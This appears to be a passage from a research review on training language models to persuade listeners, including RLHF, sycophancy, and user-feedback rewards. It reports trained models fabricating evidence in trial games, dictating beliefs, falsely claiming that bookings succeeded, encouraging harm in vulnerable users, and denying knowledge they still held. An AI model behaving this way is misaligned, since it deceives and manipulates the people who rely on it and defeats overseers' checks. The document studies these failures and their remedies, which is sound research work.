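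Shu and colleagues first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who had read explanations by leading models. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time. The researchers then trained a small network to predict, from a post and an explanation, what share of people would choose each answer. They used RL to train Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and based the reward on the logarithm of the predicted share who would choose correctly.

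In a randomised experiment, 693 new participants each read explanations from one of four trained speakers. The table gives estimated accuracy for three of the speakers, adjusted for differences between participants and posts. The fourth, trained to classify the posts correctly itself, also did worse than the speaker trained on human decisions.

| What the speaker's training rewarded | People's accuracy |
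|---|---|
| Correct decisions, predicted from human data | 63.7% |
| Correct decisions, predicted from a language model's decisions | 55.1% |
| Explanations that a judge model prefers | 51.0% |

The first two speakers differ only in whose decisions trained the simulated listener, so the 8.6-point gap is good evidence that human data helps. The language model that stood in for people was right 76.4% of the time, apparently because it could recognise AI writing without help. Its decisions therefore contained little information about which explanations people need.

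The simulated listener's accuracy is harder to assess. It predicted 71.0% of individual decisions on new posts, close to the maximum of 72.9% that Shu and colleagues calculated. But they calculated that maximum by taking the most common of about four decisions per explanation and checking it against those same decisions. Even decisions made by coin toss would score about 69% this way. The true maximum is therefore probably lower than 72.9%, which makes 71.0% on new posts surprisingly high. The experiment with new participants is much stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on this figure.

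All four groups read explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done alone or with only the model's verdict. The hints may also partly give away that verdict. Shu and colleagues note that "balanced" contrasts suggest an AI author, while "informal" language suggests a person. A reader could follow such cues without getting better at judging the text.

The logarithm in the reward may also have lowered accuracy. Suppose the speaker thinks a post is 70% likely to be AI-written and can influence what share of people say so. The average log reward is highest when 70% of people say "AI", and 58% of decisions are then correct on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If everyone said "AI", the average would be 70%. A log score suits a listener who reports a probability, but when each person has to choose one answer, rewarding the predicted share of correct decisions directly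 would match the goal better. Shu and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

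## Rewarding a speaker for changing the listener's mind

A persuasion reward is not checked against the ground truth, so how much a speaker gains by misleading depends on how the listener reasons. Economists worked out much of the theory long before anyone trained language models to persuade.

### What a careful listener can learn from a biased speaker

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed cheap talk, in which a speaker who knows some value sends a message to a listener who has to act on it, and can lie without penalty. The listener knows what the speaker wants and interprets each message accordingly. Once both have settled on strategies that neither wants to change, the message in effect reveals only a range that contains the true value. The listener can do better when their interests are closer.

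Suppose the owner of a used car knows its quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The buyer wants to estimate that quality accurately, but the owner wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. Exact reports can't work, because if the buyer believed them, the owner of a 50-point car would say 60, and if the buyer subtracted 10 points to correct for this, the owner would say 70.

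A code with two messages does work. If the owner says "below 30", the buyer estimates 15, the middle of that range, and if the owner says "above 30", the buyer estimates 65. The owner of a 20-point car wants an estimate of 30, and 15 is closer to that than 65 is, so the owner does best by truthfully saying "below 30". The owner of a 30-point car wants an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so that owner has no preference between the two messages.

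The buyer wouldn't believe finer distinctions from this owner. With a bias of 5 points instead of 10, the owner could credibly distinguish up to three ranges. With a bias of 25 points or more, the buyer learns nothing. A listener also learns nothing whenever one player's gain is the other's loss, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

### A prosecutor who persuades without lying

A speaker can do better if listeners know the speaker can't misreport the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, while the prosecutor always wants a conviction. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run, the judge knows how those tests work, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the results in full.

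If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the prosecutor's best test gives the result "guilty" for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees this result thinks the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty. At 50%, the two verdicts are equally good to her, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. The prosecutor could ensure this by making the test flag very slightly fewer innocent people.

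| Evidence, for 100 defendants | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| A test that is always right | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's chosen test | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| The same test, but the prosecutor can lie about the result | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. She reasons correctly, yet she reaches no more right verdicts than she would without evidence. In the last row, the prosecutor would report "guilty" every time, so the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. The rule against lying helps the prosecutor because it makes his evidence believable.

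Because the judge is rational, her beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to her starting belief, a condition called Bayes plausibility. Here she puts the probability of guilt at 50% in 60 cases and 0% in the other 40, which averages 30%. The prosecutor can't raise her belief on average, and gains only because a belief of 50% is enough for her to convict. If his reward were the average change in her belief, it would be zero for any test.

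A speaker therefore can't mislead a rational listener on average, but the listener may still learn much less than the speaker could have revealed. A credulous listener can also be misled on average.

### Training a prosecutor on old trials

Wei and colleagues built a similar game from records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each of the 1,221 cases has a charge and a numbered list of evidence. The speaker plays the prosecutor and sees the list, while the listener plays a judge who sees the charge but not the list. The speaker makes three speeches, and after each one the listener gives a probability that the defendant is guilty.

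The speaker's reward is the listener's final probability minus its starting one, plus a small bonus for following the required format. The speaker argues for conviction in every case, however weak the evidence. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The listener was a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which stayed fixed. A neutral version started each case at 0.5, while a stubborn version started at 0.1 and was told to demand overwhelming evidence.

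The prompts matter for interpreting the results. The speaker's prompt asked it to be honest about what it presented. The listener's prompt warned that the prosecutor might hold back evidence, but said that any evidence revealed would be true. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from games in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Wei and colleagues' listener was told it was in the second kind of game, although the speaker could in fact lie without penalty.

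With the stubborn listener, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The largest possible shift was 0.9, so the trained speakers left a listener that was meant to be sceptical about 96% sure of guilt on average. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six.

The shift alone doesn't prove that the listener was credulous, because its starting belief of 10% came from a prompt and may have been far too low for these defendants. But after training, the speakers produced a larger shift on the same test cases, using far more invented evidence and no new real evidence.

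In one case, a sailor accused two men of stealing his bag of clothes. A constable had found the clothes under a bed in one defendant's room. The trained 4B speaker began with mostly real evidence, which raised the listener's belief from 0.10 to 0.45. The listener explained that its belief was not higher partly because there was no confession and no eyewitness. In its next speech, the speaker cited a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a public house, timed at 8:17 p.m. Neither was in the evidence, and the trial took place before 1914, when such a video could not have existed.

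The listener's objections had shown the speaker what evidence to invent, which may be why scepticism made the problem worse. A speaker has more reason to make up evidence when the listener demands stronger evidence but can't check it. After training with the neutral listener, the 4B speaker fabricated evidence in 73% of games, compared with nearly all games after training with the stubborn one.

After the 8B model was trained on the courtroom task, its fabrications more than doubled on the house-showing and nutrition tasks, which were not part of its training. But all three tasks are alike in that the speaker must persuade a listener who can't check the facts.

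### Honest and dishonest arguments that worked

Wei and colleagues had the listener model audit each transcript for 42 persuasion strategies. They classed 31 as aligned, such as logical argument and citing experts, and 11 as misaligned. Some of the misaligned ones distort the facts, such as inventing or misstating evidence. Others are coercive, such as telling the judge what probability to believe or claiming that the defendant has to prove innocence.

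Training increased the number of different misaligned strategies per game by more than 25%. Inventing evidence, misstating it and telling the listener what to believe increased the most. In one forgery case, the trained 8B speaker invented a sworn confession, then told the listener that the probability of guilt was now at least 98%.

The auditor counted a claim as fabricated only if it included a specific detail, such as a named witness, a document or a date, that appeared nowhere in the case. It didn't count unfair conclusions drawn from real evidence, so the figure of six per game excludes many claims that could mislead.

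The researchers then used 8,800 transcripts from the two models to look for strategies associated with larger shifts in belief. Some cases have stronger evidence than others, and some prompts produce more persuasive speeches. The researchers therefore subtracted the average effects of the case, the prompt and the model before calculating how closely the use of each strategy was related to the listener's final belief.

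Misstating evidence, dictating beliefs and fabricating information had some of the strongest positive relationships with persuasion. Logical appeals also did well, as did anchoring (using an early piece of information as a reference point for later ones), so honest persuasion was often effective. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, so training could reinforce whichever was easier to find.

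These are correlations, so they don't show how much any one strategy moved the listener. A speech that invents a confession will probably also build a logical argument on it, so the correlation for logical appeals may partly reflect the effect of the invented confession.

### Whether the speaker knew it was fabricating

A speaker that invents a confession is lying if it knows that the confession isn't in the evidence, but not if it has lost track of what the evidence contains. To tell these cases apart, Wei and colleagues took versions of each speaker from before, halfway through and after training, and collected claims that each version had fabricated. They then asked all three versions of the same speaker whether each claim about the case was true.

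They questioned the speaker in two ways. For the direct question, they gave the speaker the case and its evidence without the trial conversation. For the in-role question, they returned the speaker to the point in the trial just before the speech containing the fabrication, and the judge asked about the claim and required a truthful answer.

A given version of a speaker recognised later fabrications more easily than earlier ones, so the fabrications were becoming more blatant. But later versions were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same fabrications. Speakers also made more mistakes when they answered in role. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication is deception and some is hallucination, by which they mean that the speaker doesn't recognise that a claim is unsupported.

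The evidence for hallucination is weaker than it looks. The in-role question comes from the judge the speaker is trying to persuade, so a speaker that knows the claim is false still has an incentive to call it true. Some of the extra mistakes could therefore be further lies. The direct question mostly avoids this problem, but the test used only fabricated claims, so a trained speaker that had become more likely to answer "true" to any claim would also have seemed worse at recognising fabrications.

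The speaker's private reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. In one case, the speaker received a list of forbidden strategies, wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, and then presented an invented letter from the victim's secretary. It dated the letter 1 November but placed it a week before the assault, which happened on 3 November. The letter could be a lie, but it also looks like a small model losing track of the facts.

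### Attempts to keep the speaker honest

Wei and colleagues first tried to prevent the problem before RL began. They gave the speaker a prompt defining all 42 strategies and forbidding the 11 misaligned ones. They also trained some speakers to imitate 614 clean transcripts, in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. These transcripts came from either the speaker's original model or OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how much each step reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game before any RL.

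| Preparation | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy guidance in the prompt | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean demonstrations | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean demonstrations | 45.1% | 16.4% |

Most of this benefit disappeared once RL began to reward belief shifts. Speakers that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved than the others, but they too returned to misaligned strategies, which this reward encouraged.

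The researchers then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that the auditor found in a game. All the speakers in this test had the guidance prompt, and training ran for 200 steps. The percentages in the table appear to be changes from the untrained model.

| Training with the penalty | Misaligned strategies, 4B and 8B | Belief shift, 4B and 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance only | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
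| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

Combining guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and the penalty worked best, giving the small Qwen models a balance between persuasion and good behaviour comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Demonstrations from the speaker's own model added little once the penalty was applied, perhaps because they didn't show the speaker any honest arguments it wasn't already using.

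Rewarding honesty still made the models less persuasive. If the percentages start from the untrained model, the best combination reached a belief shift of about 0.64 for the 4B model and 0.55 for the 8B model, compared with 0.86 for both under the plain persuasion reward. Some of that reduction is desirable, since a prosecutor with a weak case ought to be less convincing.

The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. Its design may be partly responsible, because it applies only once to each kind of strategy, however often the speaker uses it. If an invented witness raises the listener's belief by 0.4, the speaker still gains 0.1 after the penalty, and it can then invent a document and a second witness without further penalty. Penalizing every fabricated claim would remove this loophole, but Wei and colleagues didn't test that.

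The 11 misaligned strategies also don't include leaving things out. In the case of the stolen clothes, the speaker with the best combination of training used real evidence and raised the listener's belief to 0.82 in two speeches, but neither speech mentioned a witness who said she had carried the bag to her own bed and didn't know how it reached the room where the constable found it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has to report results in full, whereas this one can see the results and then choose which to report, even if false statements are penalized.

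The same model served as the listener, the auditor used for the penalty and the auditor in the final test, so a speaker could have learned to hide fabrications from it. Human annotators reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 transcripts, including some from speakers trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. This gives some reassurance, but the annotators were reviewing verdicts the model had already given, which may have made them more likely to agree.

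Finally, the researchers tried to teach the speaker to recognise fabrications by also training it during RL to label claims as true or false. The fabricated claims averaged about 10 words and the real evidence about 33, so the speaker could have learned to judge by length alone. To prevent this, the researchers added real evidence with one detail changed, labelled false, and paraphrased evidence, labelled true.

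The speaker became almost perfect at recognising fabrications, but it used nearly as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalty improved speakers' behaviour without making them much better at recognising fabrications. Confusion is therefore probably not the main cause of the misconduct. If false claims increase its reward, a speaker has no incentive to avoid them, even when it can recognise them.

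A 14-billion-parameter speaker showed the same pattern, and the penalty also reduced misaligned strategies on the house-showing and nutrition tasks. None of these remedies changed the listener, which still treated all the evidence it heard as true. A listener that learned how often this prosecutor invents evidence would reduce the reward for fabrication, but it would also have to give real evidence less weight, as the judge does when the prosecutor can lie about the test.

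### Whether the same tricks work on other listeners

Several studies show that much of a trained speaker's persuasive power carries over to new listeners, so it doesn't come only from the quirks of the one it trained with. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade one fixed listener, Llama-3.1-8B, of controversial claims, then tested it with two other listeners. The table shows how much the listeners' support for a claim rose over three rounds, on a scale from 1 to 7. PPO and GRPO are the two RL algorithms used to train the speaker.

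| Listener | Untrained speaker | Trained with PPO | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Training helped more with Mistral than with the listener used in training, but less than half as much with Qwen. The listeners also differed in how easily they changed their views. Even the untrained speaker moved Mistral much further than the trained speaker moved Llama. The study didn't count false statements, so it doesn't show whether the speaker had learned better arguments or tricks that work on several models.

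*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports a similar spread. A speaker trained with Qwen3-14B as the listener won acceptance from that model 52% of the time, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time and from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 45% of the time. With each listener, the speaker did better than models that had only been prompted to persuade. The rate may be higher with GPT-5.6 Luna only because that model agrees more easily.

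Wei and colleagues tested their speakers with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the stubborn listener and found much the same trade-offs between persuasion and misaligned strategies. We'd expect this if the speakers persuade mainly by inventing evidence. A signed confession is strong evidence of guilt to any listener that believes it exists, whereas the strings of odd tokens in the coloured-shapes game worked only on the network that had rewarded them.

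Tricks that depend on a listener's tastes seem to carry over less well to other listeners. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small Qwen model to write the next line of an everyday conversation. Another copy of the same model set the reward by judging how closely the line matched what a person had written. The trained model learned to write very long replies, offer several alternative lines in brackets and repeat earlier lines word for word. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge.

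Before training, the small judge seemed a reasonable substitute for the stronger one because their scores on 100 samples had a correlation above 0.5. But training pushed the speaker toward lines that the small judge overrated, so that agreement could no longer be relied on. Human judges had preferred the untrained model's line to the real one 36.5% of the time, but by the end of training they never preferred the speaker's line.

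Some exploits don't carry over to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained speaker models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if a judge model accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. On the training questions, each judge accepted wrong answers from the speaker trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the gap was only 3 points. The speakers had mostly memorised particular wrong answers that their judge accepted.

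A judge's doubts about a whole category of questions did carry over to the speaker. Yue and Vance made the judges strict so that speakers would learn to abstain. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave in training about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama then answered "I don't know" to 98% of new questions about former capitals it had known before training. When the researchers blocked that phrase, it gave the right capital for 94% of them. The reward had taught it to deny knowledge it still had, which is dishonest in the strict sense.

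Using several judges didn't help, because they rejected many of the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three judges from other developers also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. When the reward was a majority vote of five judges, the two models in the study stopped giving 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. The listeners in the coloured-shapes game disagreed about gibberish, but judges trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

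Agreement among model listeners is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of which arguments would change someone's mind with records of arguments that had done so. Every model agreed only slightly with the human results. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and to whether an argument stayed on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A speaker trained on such listeners might rely heavily on official-sounding evidence, as Wei and colleagues' prosecutor did. Their experiment does not show how many human jurors would have believed that evidence.

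## When the listener is a human rater

Companies train most chatbots partly on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this listener game, the listeners are human raters, who read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. RL then trains the speaker to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a KL penalty.

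The most common kind of reward model gives each answer a score and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is A's score minus B's. If raters prefer A 73% of the time, A's score is about one point higher. The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. Raters who can check the answers will tend to prefer correct ones, so the scores will partly track accuracy. When raters can't check, the same training rewards persuasion, much as the reward for shifting a model listener's belief does.

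### How training amplifies a small bias

People often prefer answers that agree with them. A speaker trained on their choices can become sycophantic, meaning that it endorses a user's beliefs even when they are false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Under ideal training, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to

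original probability × exp(score ÷ KL coefficient).

Suppose a user states a false belief. Before training, the speaker agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80%. Raters slightly prefer agreement, choosing it over a correction 55% of the time, so agreement scores 0.20 higher. A smaller KL coefficient lets training move the speaker further from its starting behaviour.

| KL coefficient | Speaker agrees with the false belief |
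|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

In general, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(score ÷ KL coefficient) is higher for the speaker's agreeing answers than for its corrections. A few agreeing answers with very high scores can therefore increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. A speaker that rarely agreed with the false belief before training is partly protected. If it agreed 1% of the time, a coefficient of 0.1 would raise that only to 7%.

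Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and that the gap predicted whether training made a speaker more or less sycophantic. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising (0.20 in the example). But a penalty on all agreement would also discourage the speaker from agreeing with users who are right, and limiting it to agreement with false beliefs would require knowing which beliefs are false.

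### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first detailed test of whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, the speaker answered a question about a long passage from the QuALITY dataset by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem from the APPS dataset.

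They trained the question-answering speaker, a version of Llama-2-7B, with two reward models. The task-specific one imitated people's judgements of arguments about these passages. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers.

For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests supplied with the problem. This reward agreed with people's verdicts nearly as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, respectively).

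They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements: before, after | False acceptances: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
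| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The speakers hardly became more accurate, yet people approved their answers more often. The paper's headline figures of 24.1% and 18.3% are the percentage-point rises in false acceptances for the first and last rows. The researchers calculated them only from questions that the speaker got wrong both before and after training, so the rises reflect more convincing errors. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

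Raters' carelessness doesn't explain the result. Readers used their full three minutes with both speakers, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained speaker's code and wrote more tests for it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the speakers became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

Before training, the question-answering speaker often invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, it kept its arguments consistent, picked out favourable passages and invented more believable evidence. In one answer about academic publishing, it supported the wrong option with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed, citing those statistics.

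The trained programming speaker wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed all of those tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained speaker's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained speaker also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

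### Missing text in the training data

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) and found two serious problems with the question-answering task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The code also cut the passages to roughly a tenth of their average length before the speaker read them. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

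The critics first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the speaker and the general reward model the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the speaker reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they restored the missing-text problems but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains most of the failure to learn, but changing the model or prompts also helped.

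According to the critics, Wen and colleagues defended the flawed reward models as deliberate, since real evaluators also have limited information. The paper didn't mention these limits, though they matter for its main claim. If a speaker can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it, the speaker can learn little except how to sound right. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading without making them more accurate.

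The human results still show that arguments trained in this way can fool people who have the passage in front of them. The critics didn't repeat the human study, so it is unclear whether the 28% of answers their speaker still got wrong had also become more convincing. They also didn't retrain the programming speaker. The code cut about a third of the programming problems short and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. But most problems were complete, and the reward at least depended on running the programs, so the programming result seems more reliable.

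### Approval from real users

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on approval from a product's users, rather than paid raters, has already led to misleading models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

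Before the release, automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response. The trial mainly measured approval, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please users. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the incident doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

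Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured the effect of one such reward on Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which messages users would mark with a heart, as they do for about 0.1% of messages. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight this prediction received, and randomly assigned users to them. A small weight increased hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28%. The model's tone became more "bubbly", while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began adding endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

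*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later Meta study, concluded that reward models trained on user ratings were unsuitable for direct use in RL. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and often didn't give one to a useful clarifying question. The reward models therefore gave higher scores to flattery and long answers. The developers kept the ratings only as an extra score for choosing among sampled answers.

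Ratings may also favour conversations that do users more serious harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs up at a higher rate than conversations in general.

A speaker might try to keep a user's approval by correcting mistakes gently, but the user may then miss the correction. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response. Some responses objected indirectly or mixed the objection with praise. Most forms of objection did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate.

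### Users who are easier to influence

Unlike a paid rater, a user often tells the chatbot about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a speaker would learn to use this information to exploit some users and not others. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with ordinary safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, played by other language models that were prompted to rate in flawed ways. These users gave a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings with KTO.

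| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the speaker learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim that it had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on a harmful choice | A good experience after making the choice | To leave out the dangers |
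| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Short background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The speaker learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and suitable advice to everyone else. This also happened when the notes didn't call the vulnerable users gullible.

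In a simplified example, 98% of users approve only of good advice and 2% approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone good advice wins approval from 98% of users. A speaker can win approval from the rest by giving them encouragement instead, if it can tell who they are. Paid raters usually reveal nothing about themselves, so a speaker can exploit only the weaknesses that many of them share.

Targeting is also hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the speaker trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harm in therapy chats, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

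Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task it replaced one form of deception with another. The speaker stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

The study shows what a speaker can learn from flawed ratings, but not how common such ratings are. Williams and colleagues wrote the flaws into the simulation and tested no real users. They describe the setting with advice on harmful choices as unrealistic. The background notes probably made vulnerable users easier to identify than they would be in a single ordinary chat, though a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have similar information.

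### Delaying the rating until the outcome is known

Even a sensible user may be unable to rate advice accurately straight away, because its quality depends on what happens next. *RLHS*, which collects ratings after simulated outcomes, explores this with an online shop. A buyer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the speaker can see a table of features for three products, so the buyer has to ask.

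The researchers measured how well each purchase served the buyer. Buying a product without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. As training on immediate ratings continued, simulated buyers became more satisfied while their purchases got worse, until the average score was negative.

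In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained on these immediate ratings had become confused about the products. They varied the information Llama-3-8B had about the required feature and recorded how often the model claimed that the product had it.

| Information given to the model | Claims the feature is present: before, after training |
|---|---|
| The feature is present | 87.5%, 97.8% |
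| Nothing about the feature | 20.9%, 84.5% |
| The feature is absent | 11.8%, 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common. When the model said that a product had the feature, its information supported the claim 73% of the time before training and 39% afterwards. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. By this measure, its beliefs about which products had the feature were still largely accurate, but its claims had become much less likely to match them. If the measure is sound, the training made the model dishonest in the strict sense.

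With delayed ratings, the simulated buyer rates the speaker only after choosing a product and learning whether it has the required feature. A speaker that falsely promises 8K resolution then gets a low rating. Admitting that no television has it may disappoint the buyer, but it prevents a bad purchase.

Delaying the rating ties approval back to the truth because the rating then depends on the outcome, which a simulator produces without using the speaker's claims. An immediate rating depends on the buyer's expectations, which the speaker's words can raise. With a delayed rating, the speaker can still influence which product the buyer chooses, but not what features that product has.

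In a study with 200 people, some shopped with a model trained on immediate ratings and others with one trained on delayed ratings. They rated the model from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product.

| Training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Purchase score | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
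| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Delayed ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two models almost equally before learning the outcome, so their immediate ratings did not reveal that one model was leading them into bad purchases. The model trained on delayed ratings also did better on general tests of hallucination, although it was trained only on shopping.

*RLHS* argues that a simulator's errors give the speaker no reason to deceive, because nothing the speaker says changes them. But the speaker can still learn those errors in training. If the simulator wrongly treats a product as reliable, the speaker will earn high ratings for recommending it. The shop is an easy case because a table lists the relevant facts. As the paper acknowledges, the effects of advice are much harder to simulate when they develop over many stages.

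A delayed rating can also fail to reflect what the user lost by passing up a good option. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If training used the same rule, the delayed rating would not penalize a speaker for wrongly talking someone out of a good purchase. The booking assistant learned a similar strategy. *RLHS* also tested a version that reveals the full set of outcomes, which should reduce this problem, but outside a simulation people rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

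Delaying the rating also doesn't help if the user is still enjoying the harmful outcome when they give it. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, the simulated users made a harmful choice, had a good experience and then rated the speaker highly. Training on such ratings would reward bad advice, so the delay has to be long enough for the harm to appear.

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help when users eventually discover that they received bad advice, but it may not help with flattery, which people can go on enjoying. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave hearts more often were also more likely to still be using Meta's chatbot a week later, so continued use is poor evidence that a chatbot has told its users the truth.

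## Natural language autoencoders, in which a listener rebuilds a model's internal state

In the online-shop experiment, a table of features showed whether the speaker had lied about a television. Nobody has such a table for what goes on inside a language model. As a model reads, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B). Activations contain what the model has computed so far about the text and what might come next, but people can't read them.

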